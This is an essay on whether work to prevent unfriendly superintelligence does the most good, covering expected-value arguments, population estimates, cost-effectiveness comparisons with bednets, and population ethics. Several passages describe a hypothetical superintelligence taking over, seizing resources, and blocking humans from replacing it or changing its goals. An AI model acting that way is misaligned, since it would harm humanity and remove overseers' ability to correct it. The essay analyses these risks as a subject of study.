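# Is preventing unfriendly superintelligence the most altruistic use of effort?

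## The claim, its terms and its premises

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that work to prevent an unfriendly superintelligence does more good for others than any other use of the same time or money. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain of interest. An unfriendly one pursues goals that its makers and the other beings it affects would not endorse.

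The argument is based on the number of lives at stake. Humanity may be near the start of its history, and if it survives, the beings who live later could vastly outnumber those alive now. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could prevent those lives or make them go badly. So a person who lowers the chance of that outcome even slightly might do more good, on average, than one who spends a career treating the sick. In this debate, "AI safety work" means the technical research and policy work meant to lower that chance.

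### What the words mean

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community does not qualify either. Its members can together do things that no individual could, but they are not a single intellect, and, to use Bostrom's example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the community as a whole.

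"Unfriendly" is the older word for what most researchers now call "misaligned". It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, who used "Friendly AI", with a capital F, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) for AI systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The word is slightly misleading because the danger these writers have in mind doesn't require hostility, though KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for newcomers, offered "hostile" as a synonym for "unFriendly" and pointed to the villains of *The Matrix*. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips converts first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories, without bearing anyone ill will. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explain in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic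 Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that humans need scarce resources to live, and an AI may have other uses for those resources.

A superintelligence that faithfully serves a dictator is an awkward case for the term "unfriendly", because its maker would endorse its goals but hardly anyone else would. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) treat this as a separate worry from a takeover by the AI itself.

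A sentient being is any being that can have good or bad experiences, whether human, animal or digital. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Philosophers dispute whether such a mind would be sentient, though Greaves and MacAskill think the leading theories of mind allow it. The answer matters a lot because digital minds could exist in great numbers soon after the first one is made. Bostrom points out that each further copy would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware.

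An existential catastrophe, following Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), is an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroys most of its potential. It can be extinction, or survival in a condition from which humanity never recovers. A superintelligence that displaced humanity would itself be Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom nevertheless lists "badly programmed superintelligence" among sudden extinctions, even though the machine in his example turns the solar system into a giant calculator and is still running at the end. If the machine counts as intelligent life, its takeover is an existential catastrophe only if most of the potential for good disappears along with the humans. Most writers on the subject assume that it would disappear.

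Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one in a hundred chance of saving 5,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 50 lives, so by this measure it is better than a project certain to save 40.

Two more terms, the total view and the person-affecting view, concern people who do not exist yet. Suppose a couple could have a child who would live happily, but they decide against it. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, so the world is now worse than it might have been, other things equal. On the person-affecting view, what matters is how acts affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so the decision harms no one, because the child never exists. The same reasoning applies to extinction, which would prevent all later generations from existing. On the total view,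 the main loss is the lives that never happen, while on the person-affecting view it is what happens to the people alive at the time.

### Two meanings of "altruistic"

People call an act altruistic when the person acted out of concern for others, but also when it did others a lot of good. An act can meet one of these conditions without the other. A researcher who takes a safety job for the salary and happens to find the decisive result does enormous good without an altruistic motive, while a man who gives his savings to a charity that wastes them acts out of concern for others but does them no good.

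The dispute over superintelligence is about how much good the work does, not the motives of the people who do it. Someone who holds the selfish view, and so weighs only the effects on their own life, may have an excellent reason to want AI to go well. They could do exactly the same work for that reason, but that reason does not show that the work is the best thing to do for others.

### All the work, or one more hour of it

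A person choosing a career or a charity needs to know how much one more hour or dollar would achieve. AI safety work as a whole could be the most valuable thing humanity does while an extra hour or dollar of it achieves very little, just as fire brigades save many lives but a town with plenty of firefighters may not need another.

Greaves and MacAskill say explicitly that their case is about an extra unit of spending. They expect diminishing returns, since sensible funders pay for the best projects first, and they call neglectedness "crucial" to the argument. When they wrote, very little money went to AI safety. They are not sure their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal thesis, and that more is needed to show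 that long-term projects would stay so valuable after large additional investment.

The value of a cause is also distinct from the value of giving to a particular organisation. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued against donating to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, answered in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that he believed both that reducing existential risk is really important and that his institute was an important place to give. A donor could accept the first claim and still give elsewhere.

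### The premises

With the terms in place, the astronomical-stakes argument (the usual case for the claim) runs as follows.

1. The future could hold a vast number of sentient beings.
2. Superintelligence will largely decide whether they exist and how they fare, and an unfriendly one would bring about a much worse future than a friendly one.
3. The result will last.
4. Effort now can change the probability of each result.
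5. Each being counts equally, whenever it lives and whether or not it would have existed anyway.
6. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

Therefore AI safety work does more good for others than any other work.

The expected gain from a piece of work is *p* × *N* × *d*, where *N* is the number of future beings whose lives are at stake, *d* is the average difference in welfare per being between the good future and the bad one, and *p* is the amount by which the work lowers the probability of the bad one. If the bad future is empty, *d* is the welfare of an average life. In that case, with *N* at 100 billion (a deliberately small figure by the standards of this literature) and *p* at one in a million, the gain is equivalent to 100,000 lives.

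Premise 3 keeps *N* large. Most effects of what people do fade or become impossible to trace, and if the effects of safety work faded within a century, only that century's lives would count towards *N*. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the world could enter a persistent state, a condition that would last extremely long once entered. Extinction is one such state. Rule by a single superintelligence could be another, because software does not age, can copy itself indefinitely and could watch for any threat to its position. Work that changes which of these states the world enters has effects that do not fade.

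Premise 5 rules out discounting welfare merely because it lies in the future. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount of that kind would defeat their argument. The premise also assumes the total view, since it treats a life that would not otherwise have existed as a gain like any other. They think the AI case partly avoids relying on this view. If a large population will exist whoever is in charge, safety work improves how those beings live, and its value does not depend on whether creating them is good. The list also leaves unstated an assumption behind *d*, that the lives in the good future would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption because most people think lives today are worth living.

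The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. All six could be true and some other work might still do more good, because asteroid detection and pandemic preparation also protect the future. Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the thesis that in today's most important decisions the best options are those that are best for the far future. AI safety is only one of their examples. Their own rough estimates rank it above work on asteroids and pandemics, but they admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure. To support "more than any other work", the claim therefore needs a comparison among risks, and the size of the future doesn't provide one.

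The opponents part from the argument at different places:

- Sceptics about digital minds, space settlement or humanity's long survival reject premise 1, or shrink its numbers.
- Those who suspect that a future run by unfriendly AI might be no worse than a human one reject the second half of premise 2.
- Anyone who expects the effects of present acts to wash out rejects premise 3.
- People who doubt that the extra dollar helps reject premise 4, and some fear worse: a commenter on GiveWell's blog asked in 2010 what would happen if a charity's attempt to reduce existential risk ended life instead.
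- Holders of the person-affecting view reject the last clause of premise 5.
- Holders of the selfish view reject premise 5 entirely.
- Those who put the prevention of suffering first deny that adding happy lives can make up for great suffering, and so dispute how the argument adds up welfare under premise 5. They worry most about s-risks, risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, which Sotala and Gloor judge comparable to extinction in severity and probability.
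- Critics of reasoning from tiny probabilities and huge prizes reject premise 6. Masrani, in *Against Longtermism*, complains that by fiddling with the numbers one could use it to defund any charity at all.

Some people accept all six premises and the conclusion but still deny that anyone ought to spend their life on this work. They don't think that being the best use of effort makes it required.

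### Where the claim came from

The Singularity Institute opened in 2000 and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI (2014), its founding premise was that Friendly AI "might be a particularly efficient way to do as much good as possible". MIRI wrote this account fourteen years later for a book on effective altruism, which may have influenced the phrasing. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* is largely about how to design an AI's goals, but he says near the start that the future of humanity is at stake, and that both success and failure could have arbitrarily large consequences.

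Bostrom supplied the ethics. In his 2002 paper he ranked the ways in which intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly by probability, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living. The following year Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued from the number of lives the reachable universe could support that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority. He singled out no particular risk there. But in *Ethical Issues*, also from 2003, he wrote that our entire future may hinge on how we set a superintelligence's first goals. Put those two papers together and the claim is nearly complete. (Only nearly, because he also thought that a carefully built superintelligence should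 arrive as soon as possible, to help with the other dangers.)

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom uses "waste" for what is lost while colonisation is delayed. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for what would be lost if civilisation failed altogether, which has caused some confusion. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for this second meaning.

The claim took its present form in effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The movement encourages comparisons between otherwise unrelated causes. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser built on the philosopher Nick Beckstead's thesis that what matters most is the path our descendants take over millions of years and more. Muehlhauser offered only a sketch, and granted that such work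 is much harder to evaluate than malaria nets. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case to a far wider public. He argued that controlling a superintelligence looks hard and that we would probably get one chance, since an unfriendly one would stop us from replacing it or changing its preferences. By the next summer, according to MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), the institute was sharing a conference with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in East Africa.

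Yudkowsky's more recent case relies less on distant generations. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a companion website. Its page *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* says that he and Soares care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors. The page also mentions the countless people alive today whom a superintelligence would kill, and a reader can care about them without accepting premise 5.

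## The case from astronomical numbers

The version of the argument that does rely on distant generations starts from an estimate of how many people they could contain. The best-known estimate is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. He points out that stars are already giving off energy that nobody uses, and that an advanced civilisation could use it to support people living good lives. Each century of delay in settling space therefore means that some number of these people never live, and he estimates how many.

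### Bostrom's count

He limits the count to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It is only a small part of the universe that humans might settle, but he thinks it big enough to make the point, and the larger the region, the likelier it is that some other civilisation gets to parts of it first. He uses three inputs:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros, or ten trillion).
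- With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could build a planet-sized computer around a star and use the star's energy to run 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so a computer needs about that much power to run one human mind. Simulating the mind's surroundings adds little.

Dividing 10⁴² by 10¹⁷ gives 10²⁵ minds per star, so 10¹³ stars would support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ lives per century, or 10²⁹ per second by his rounding.

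All of those are digital minds, so a reader who doubts that digital minds could be sentient can disregard the figure. Bostrom therefore added a second estimate that counts only biological humans. If ten billion could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. He also knew of a much higher estimate, at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which Milan Ćirković had derived from the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom set it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost energy, and no known technology comes close to doing that.

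His two figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. This doesn't trouble him, because his conclusion is the same on either.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argues that whether humanity ever settles space matters more than how soon it does. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. If settling space one second sooner adds ten trillion lives, then anyone who speeds up technology even slightly does more good than a lifetime of ordinary charity. Bostrom takes this argument for haste seriously but rejects it because it leaves out the chance that humanity never settles space at all.

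He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled universe would last a billion years, with the same number of people throughout. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future, which is also the average loss from a one-percentage-point chance of losing everything. The population cancels out, so it makes no difference here whether the supercluster holds 10³⁸ minds or 10²³ people. On the same assumptions, a ten-year pause in technology would be worth having if it lowered the risk by one in a hundred million.

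So a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. (People who care only about those already alive face a harder choice, Bostrom thinks, since most of them would die during a long delay.)

### From possible lives to expected lives

Those figures describe how many people *could* live. To work out an expected value, one needs to know how many are likely to, and in 2003 nobody had made a serious attempt at that. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tried it in what he calls a working draft. Greaves and MacAskill use six of his scenarios:

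| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

In the first row, humans last a million years, which is within the normal range for a mammal species, and their numbers stay near the 11 billion that the United Nations projected for 2100. For the Solar System, Newberry assumes population grows with the available energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times the power that reaches the Earth, so it could support about two billion times as many people. He assumes they last 2.5 billion years, half of the Sun's remaining normal lifetime. For the Milky Way, he multiplies the population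 by the number of stars and extends the duration to 2.5 trillion years, after halving it to allow for the chance that the vacuum of space is unstable. The digital rows assume that a digital mind needs about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that these minds get 1% of the sunlight.

He rounds loosely. He converts the same 2.5 billion years to 10⁸ centuries in one row and 10⁷ in the next, and he gives 10³⁵ lives for the Milky Way in his text but 10³⁶ in his table. A factor of ten hardly matters when the rows are this far apart. Greaves and MacAskill leave out his larger scenario of 10⁵⁴ lives, in which digital minds spread through every galaxy that humans could ever affect.

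Nobody knows which of these scenarios will come true, so we average over them, weighting each by its probability. The largest scenario dominates the average. Suppose a person is 99.99% sure that humans will never leave Earth and assigns the remaining 0.01% to biological humans filling the Milky Way. The Earth scenario adds about 10¹⁴ lives to the average. The Milky Way scenario adds 0.0001 × 10³⁶, or 10³², which is a billion billion times more. Cutting its probability to one in a trillion would still leave 10²⁴. Pessimism about the near future has far less effect, because even a 50% chance that no future people will exist only halves the expected number.

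This is why Greaves and MacAskill say that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. To get a much lower figure, a person has to be almost certain that humans will never settle space. They ask whether looking into the future and finding that civilisation has spread across many solar systems would be as surprising as winning the lottery.

Because some readers won't accept a conclusion that depends on a small chance of settling the galaxy, they repeat every calculation with two lower figures. Their "low" estimate is 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of settling anything bigger. Their "restricted" estimate is 10¹⁴, for a humanity that never leaves Earth and never creates digital minds. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, also reach 10¹⁴, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humans survive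 until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion people in each century.

A determined sceptic can get below 10²⁴ future lives, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill treat as a minimum, without assuming that humanity stays on Earth. Newberry describes an "extremely conservative reader" who gives humanity a one in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of settling anywhere beyond it. He reports that this reader should still expect 10²⁸ lives, but the inputs he lists multiply to about 10²³, which is still vast but a little under that minimum.

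### Persistent states

A vast future gives people today a reason to act only if they can affect it. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the near future matters more in some decisions, because the later effects fade. The exceptions are decisions that affect whether the world enters a state that persists.

Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the grass, the wind keeps moving it, so a small push now makes little difference to where it will be an hour later. But if the push sends it into a hole, it stays there. For an action to do lasting good in this way, there must be at least two persistent states the world could enter, one much better than the other. The world must not be in either yet, and people must be able to change the odds of which it enters. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humans would be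 very unlikely to evolve a second time. Human survival is also persistent, though less secure.

An asteroid can only bring about the empty future, but AI could also produce a future full of sentient beings whose lives go badly. A superintelligence that took power would want resources for almost any goal it had, so it would have a reason to settle space, where it might find a huge workforce useful. The workers could all be AI systems, and if they were sentient, the superintelligence's goals would determine how an enormous number of lives went. Greaves and MacAskill describe a second route to the same result, in which a dictator uses AI to take over the world and, before he dies, hands power to a superintelligence that shares his ideology. The dictator might also want a great number of human followers.

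Past rulers also wanted their regimes to last forever, and they failed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons why AI could change this in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. First, constitutions change partly because each generation of judges reads them differently. An AI system that enforced a constitution could prevent this, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant and treat the answer as final. Second, values change as new generations replace the old, which wouldn't happen under rulers that never age. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* cites the prospect of AI-enforced institutions to argue against the common view that extinction is the only thing people can permanently affect.

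If that is right, Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk is too narrow. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, divides the value of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, with the subscript *x* for the case where someone takes the action and *b* for the case where they do nothing. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action is worth

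(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first part comes from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving future better or worse. The article's example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would make the future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian rule. If a good future is worth 100, the first part is +1 and the second is −5. Someone who looked only at existential risk would set up the government and leave the world worse off.

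Bostrom's rule works if almost every possible future is either excellent or nearly worthless, because then only the chance of an excellent one matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that premise, partly because groups with different values may divide up space, which would leave a future of middling value. Other work could therefore compete with AI safety even for people who accept the argument from astronomical numbers. Some projects the paper recommends, such as a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, could improve the far future without making an unfriendly superintelligence any less likely.

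### The calculation for AI

For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which on GiveWell's 2020 figures save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They count only the near-term benefits of bednets. They allow that bednets could also have large effects on the far future, but think it unlikely that these would exceed the effects of projects chosen to benefit the far future.

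Their calculation for AI then runs as follows.

1. The chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the coming century is 0.1%, or 10⁻³.
2. Spending $1 billion with care would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, or 10⁻².
3. So $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.
4. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 lowers it by 10⁻¹².
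5. Multiplying by the expected number of future lives gives one trillion lives per $100 on the main estimate (10²⁴), one million on the low estimate (10¹⁸) and 100 on the restricted estimate (10¹⁴).

Even the last figure is 4,000 times what bednets achieve. For bednets to do better on the restricted estimate, $1 billion of AI safety spending would have to lower the risk by less than one in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill describe such a case, in which the risk of catastrophe is only 0.001%, $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, and $100 therefore saves 0.001 lives. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable but acknowledge that the point is contentious.

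The "lives saved" in step 5 are units of value. If a superintelligence takes over and fills space with sentient workers, the future still contains as many lives, so the figure is correct only if those lives go badly enough to make the outcome as bad as extinction. Step 1 meets this condition by including only catastrophes at least that bad. The calculation therefore leaves out takeovers that produce a mediocre but tolerable future, which would be a smaller loss.

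### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

AI safety work also has to beat other ways of protecting the future, and Greaves and MacAskill give figures for two of them.

They start from an estimate that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide has a 1 in 150 million chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids of that size would cost at most $1.2 billion. They put the chance of extinction from a pandemic at about 1 in 22,000 over a century and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce it by 1%. In *Summary*, a digest of their paper, Thornley calculates that the asteroid spending lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion and the pandemic spending by 1 in 2.2 million.

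The results in lives saved per $100 are:

| | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets in every column, although pandemic preparedness comes close in the last. (Earlier asteroid work was a better buy. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012, and by the same method it saved 0.05 lives per $100 even on the restricted estimate, twice as many as bednets.)

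AI safety comes out about 5,000 times as cost-effective as pandemic preparedness, partly because the assumed risk from AI is about 22 times higher. The rest of the gap comes from the programmes' costs. Each removes 1% of the risk it targets, but the AI programme costs $1 billion and the pandemic programme $250 billion. These costs aren't really comparable. The pandemic figure is for a general strengthening of health systems, priced at the very top of the expected range, and Greaves and MacAskill describe it as very conservative. The AI figure is for "carefully targeted" spending. If a targeted biosecurity programme could remove 1% of the pandemic risk for $1 billion, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 22.

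The risk figures could also change. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose work supplies the pandemic estimate, used three methods, the highest of which gave 1 in 50, twenty times the 0.1% assumed for AI. Greaves and MacAskill leave out the method behind the high figures because its own authors say it has important flaws. But the 0.1% for AI is deliberately low. In a survey published in 2018, the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at 5%, which would make AI's lead fifty times larger. So the calculation gives some reason to put AI first, but this ranking is much less secure than the claim that protecting the far future does more good than providing bednets.

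### Evidence and guesswork

The inputs vary in quality. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output, estimated the number of stars in the galaxy to within a factor of a few, and tracked nearly all the largest near-Earth asteroids. GiveWell has relatively strong evidence for the bednet figure. Bostrom's figure for the computing power of a star is less well supported, since it comes from an unpublished manuscript about machines that nobody has built. The claims that humans will settle space and that digital minds will be sentient rest mainly on the absence of any known obstacle.

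The AI inputs are the weakest. The 0.1% is a cautious reading of expert opinion, based on the 2018 survey and an earlier poll at a conference on global catastrophes, whose median was also 5%. No survey supports the assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. It is Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate, and their admission that they lack hard quantitative evidence applies to it most of all. At the time, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it, so $1 billion was more than thirty years of its spending, and nobody had seen what that much money would achieve.

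They rely on the size of the margin. Even if the 1% were a thousand times too high, AI safety would still beat bednets on the restricted estimate. If no current project is worth funding, a donor could pay for research into which projects would work, or invest the money until a good opportunity turns up. Strong longtermism is therefore hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that nothing people can do now has much effect on the far future and that nobody will ever find anything that does. But this doesn't help the narrower claim about AI, since the best use of $100 might be to invest it for fifty years rather than spend it on AI safety work.

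### Which ethical assumptions matter

Bostrom addresses utilitarians, but he argues that people with different values should agree with him. Someone who thinks that a good life depends on friendship, character and the appreciation of beauty, as well as on pleasure, can make the same calculation, because future people could have those things too. His conclusion also holds if some parts of value grow more slowly as lives are added, as long as another important part keeps growing with the number of lives. For example, if diversity is part of what makes a world good, the billionth settled planet may add less of it than the second did.

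Greaves and MacAskill think that caution favours preventing catastrophes over buying bednets, even though bednets almost certainly work. By caution they mean giving extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes for the world, rather than wanting to be sure that one's own donation made a difference. They say much the same about giving extra weight to the worst-off. A person who expects the future to be bad overall has no reason to prevent extinction, but still has a reason to improve a civilisation that will exist anyway, which is what much AI safety work aims to do.

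Other assumptions are harder to give up. One is that a one-in-a-trillion change in probability deserves its full weight. Another is that value keeps growing past a fairly low level. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of a hundred billion happy people, free and at peace on an unspoilt Earth, and suggests that by common sense it already has a large share of the value any future could have. Few people would trade it for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something grander. If value does level off around there, extinction would still be a terrible loss, but the difference between 10¹⁴ lives and 10⁴⁵ would hardly matter. The article replies that if the universe already contains many other civilisations, humanity can add only a little to the total, and over so small a range a curve that levels off is almost a straight line. Doubling the number of human lives would then nearly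 double the value that humanity adds.

The two papers can both be right about discounting, though they seem to disagree, because its effect depends on the kind of discount. Bostrom says that his conclusion can survive some discounting of future goods, while Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest annual rate defeats the argument. Counting every future life as a thousandth of a present one would cut 10²⁴ to 10²¹ and change nothing important. But an annual rate compounds, so at 1% a year a life lived 10,000 years from now counts for about 10⁻⁴⁴ of a life today. All the 10³⁸ lives that Bostrom's supercluster could hold in that century would together count for less than one present life. If humans never leave Earth, the same rate shrinks the whole future to the equivalent of about ten billion present lives. The $100 spent on AI safety then saves 0.01 lives, fewer than the same amount spent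 on bednets.

Greaves and colleagues defend a zero discount rate with an example in which you can prevent either one person from being tortured a decade from now or two people from being tortured a century from now, and nothing else depends on the choice. They think you clearly should save the two. Anyone who discounts at 1% a year has to save the one, because after the extra ninety years of discounting, the two together count for only about 0.8 as much as the one. Nearly all moral philosophers agree with Greaves and colleagues. Economists are more divided. In a survey of discounting specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% endorsed a zero rate.

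## Altruism limited to people who exist anyway

On the person-affecting view, people who might never live don't count, even with a zero discount rate. This removes nearly all the lives from the case for preventing unfriendly superintelligence. On the strictest version, only the 8 billion or so people alive now count, instead of Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ expected future lives.

This view isn't selfish, since someone who holds it may give most of their income to strangers on another continent. They only deny that altruism includes a reason to bring more people into existence.

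### The case for the view

The argument assumes that an act harms a person only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and that someone who is never born can't be worse off. In the 1970s the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the resulting attitude by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

The total view, the main rival to the person-affecting view, has implications that many people find hard to accept. As Lewis (2018) sketches it in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, the total view holds that creating someone who lives 50 happy years is just as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone who already exists. A fertility clinic could do as much good as a cancer ward. The total view also leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some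 much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The person-affecting view gives no reason to create that larger population.

### The non-identity problem

The view faces a problem because almost anything people do on a large scale changes who is born later. A new law or industry affects where people work and whom they meet. Even a couple who would have met anyway may conceive a month later, with a different egg and sperm, and so have a different child.

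Parfit made the problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a society that uses up its resources to live better now, so that people a few centuries later live much worse than people would have under a thriftier policy. But under that policy, different people would have been born. If the lives of those who do exist are still worth living, the society's choice hasn't made any of them worse off, so it doesn't seem wrong on the person-affecting view. The same goes for a superintelligence that gives the people of 2300 lives that are poor but worth living, if different people would have existed under a better superintelligence.

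Bostrom accepts this consequence in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*. He says the person-affecting view can in principle give weight to future people, but in practice our choices determine which future people there will be, so we can make hardly any of them better or worse off. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which may become particular people.

Some defenders of the view accept the consequence too. Others widen the view to compare how well people fare in one outcome with how well their replacements fare in the other. This wider version implies that the wasteful society acts wrongly. But its defenders must give up the idea that a wrong needs a victim, which was the original view's main attraction, and they need a further rule for cases in which one outcome contains far more people than the other.

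A middle position counts particular people who will exist whatever we choose, even if they aren't alive yet. Lewis illustrates it with a bomb on a thousand-year timer. The bomb will hurt no one alive today, but it doesn't affect who is born before it goes off, so its victims would have existed anyway and it leaves them worse off.

### Happy lives and miserable lives

Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who is certain to suffer terribly and die at two, but few think it wrong not to conceive a happy child. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. A simple person-affecting view can't explain it, because if existing can't be better for the happy child than never existing, it's hard to see how existing could be worse for the miserable one.

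The usual reply is that if the parents have the miserable child, someone exists who can complain about their decision, but if they don't have the happy child, no one does. This explains the asymmetry, but it has an awkward consequence for extinction. A long future would surely contain some miserable lives. If those count against it and the happy lives count for nothing, preventing the whole future would be an improvement, however rare the misery. Defenders can answer that happy lives may offset miserable ones even though happy lives alone give no reason to create people.

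John Broome found a further problem with calling the addition of a person "neutral". Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If "neutral" means "equally good", each world with the child is exactly as good as the world without. The two worlds with the child must then be equally good as well, which they plainly aren't. A defender can reply that worlds with and without an extra person can't be ranked precisely, so neither is better and they aren't exactly equal either. Every view in population ethics has some problem of this kind, so these problems don't refute the person-affecting view, but they do make it hard to be confident in any single version of it.

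### Digital minds that will exist either way

Greaves and MacAskill hope to avoid much of this dispute, because a superintelligence might create a vast digital population whoever controls it. But even if some digital minds are sure to exist either way, they may not be the same ones, since a friendly superintelligence and an unfriendly one would probably run different programs for different purposes. On the wide version of the view, safety work is still enormously valuable, because one population would fare much better than the other. On a version that counts only particular individuals, safety work does nothing for most of those minds. The exceptions are any minds so miserable that they would have grounds to complain about being created.

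Digital minds may differ from humans in this respect, because a particular child can come only from one egg and one sperm, while anyone with a stored copy of a program can run it years later. If a sentient AI system existed before a superintelligence took over, the same mind might go on existing whether the superintelligence was friendly or unfriendly, and fare well or badly depending on which it was. The number of such minds depends on whether a copy is the same individual as the original. If every copy is someone new, altruism limited to people who exist anyway still excludes most of the vast future population.

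### The cost of saving a present life

On the strictest version, which counts only people alive today, bednets do roughly three times as much good per dollar as AI safety spending. This estimate is not Greaves and MacAskill's, but it uses their assumption that $1 billion of safety spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻⁵. Across 8 billion people, that saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, whereas bednets save a life for about $4,000.

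Those inputs include a risk of only 0.1%. At 5%, the median answer in the 2018 survey of AI researchers, the same spending saves a life for $250, a sixteenth of the cost with bednets. AI spending and bednets are equally cost-effective at a risk of about 0.3%. The $4,000 figure for bednets dates from 2020, but the cost would have to more than triple before AI spending became the better option under the cautious inputs.

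Bednets compare better when we count years of life instead of lives, because they mostly save small children. These children have perhaps 60 years ahead of them, whereas the average person alive today has about 40. Bednets cost about $67 per year of life saved, while AI safety costs about $310 on the cautious inputs and $6 at 5% risk.

Accounting for when the catastrophe might happen also favors bednets. If it is equally likely in every year of the century, on average about 40% of today's population will still be alive when it comes, because the average person lives through about 40 of those 100 years. This raises the cautious estimate from $12,500 to about $31,000 per life. If most of the danger falls in the next decade or two, the increase is much smaller.

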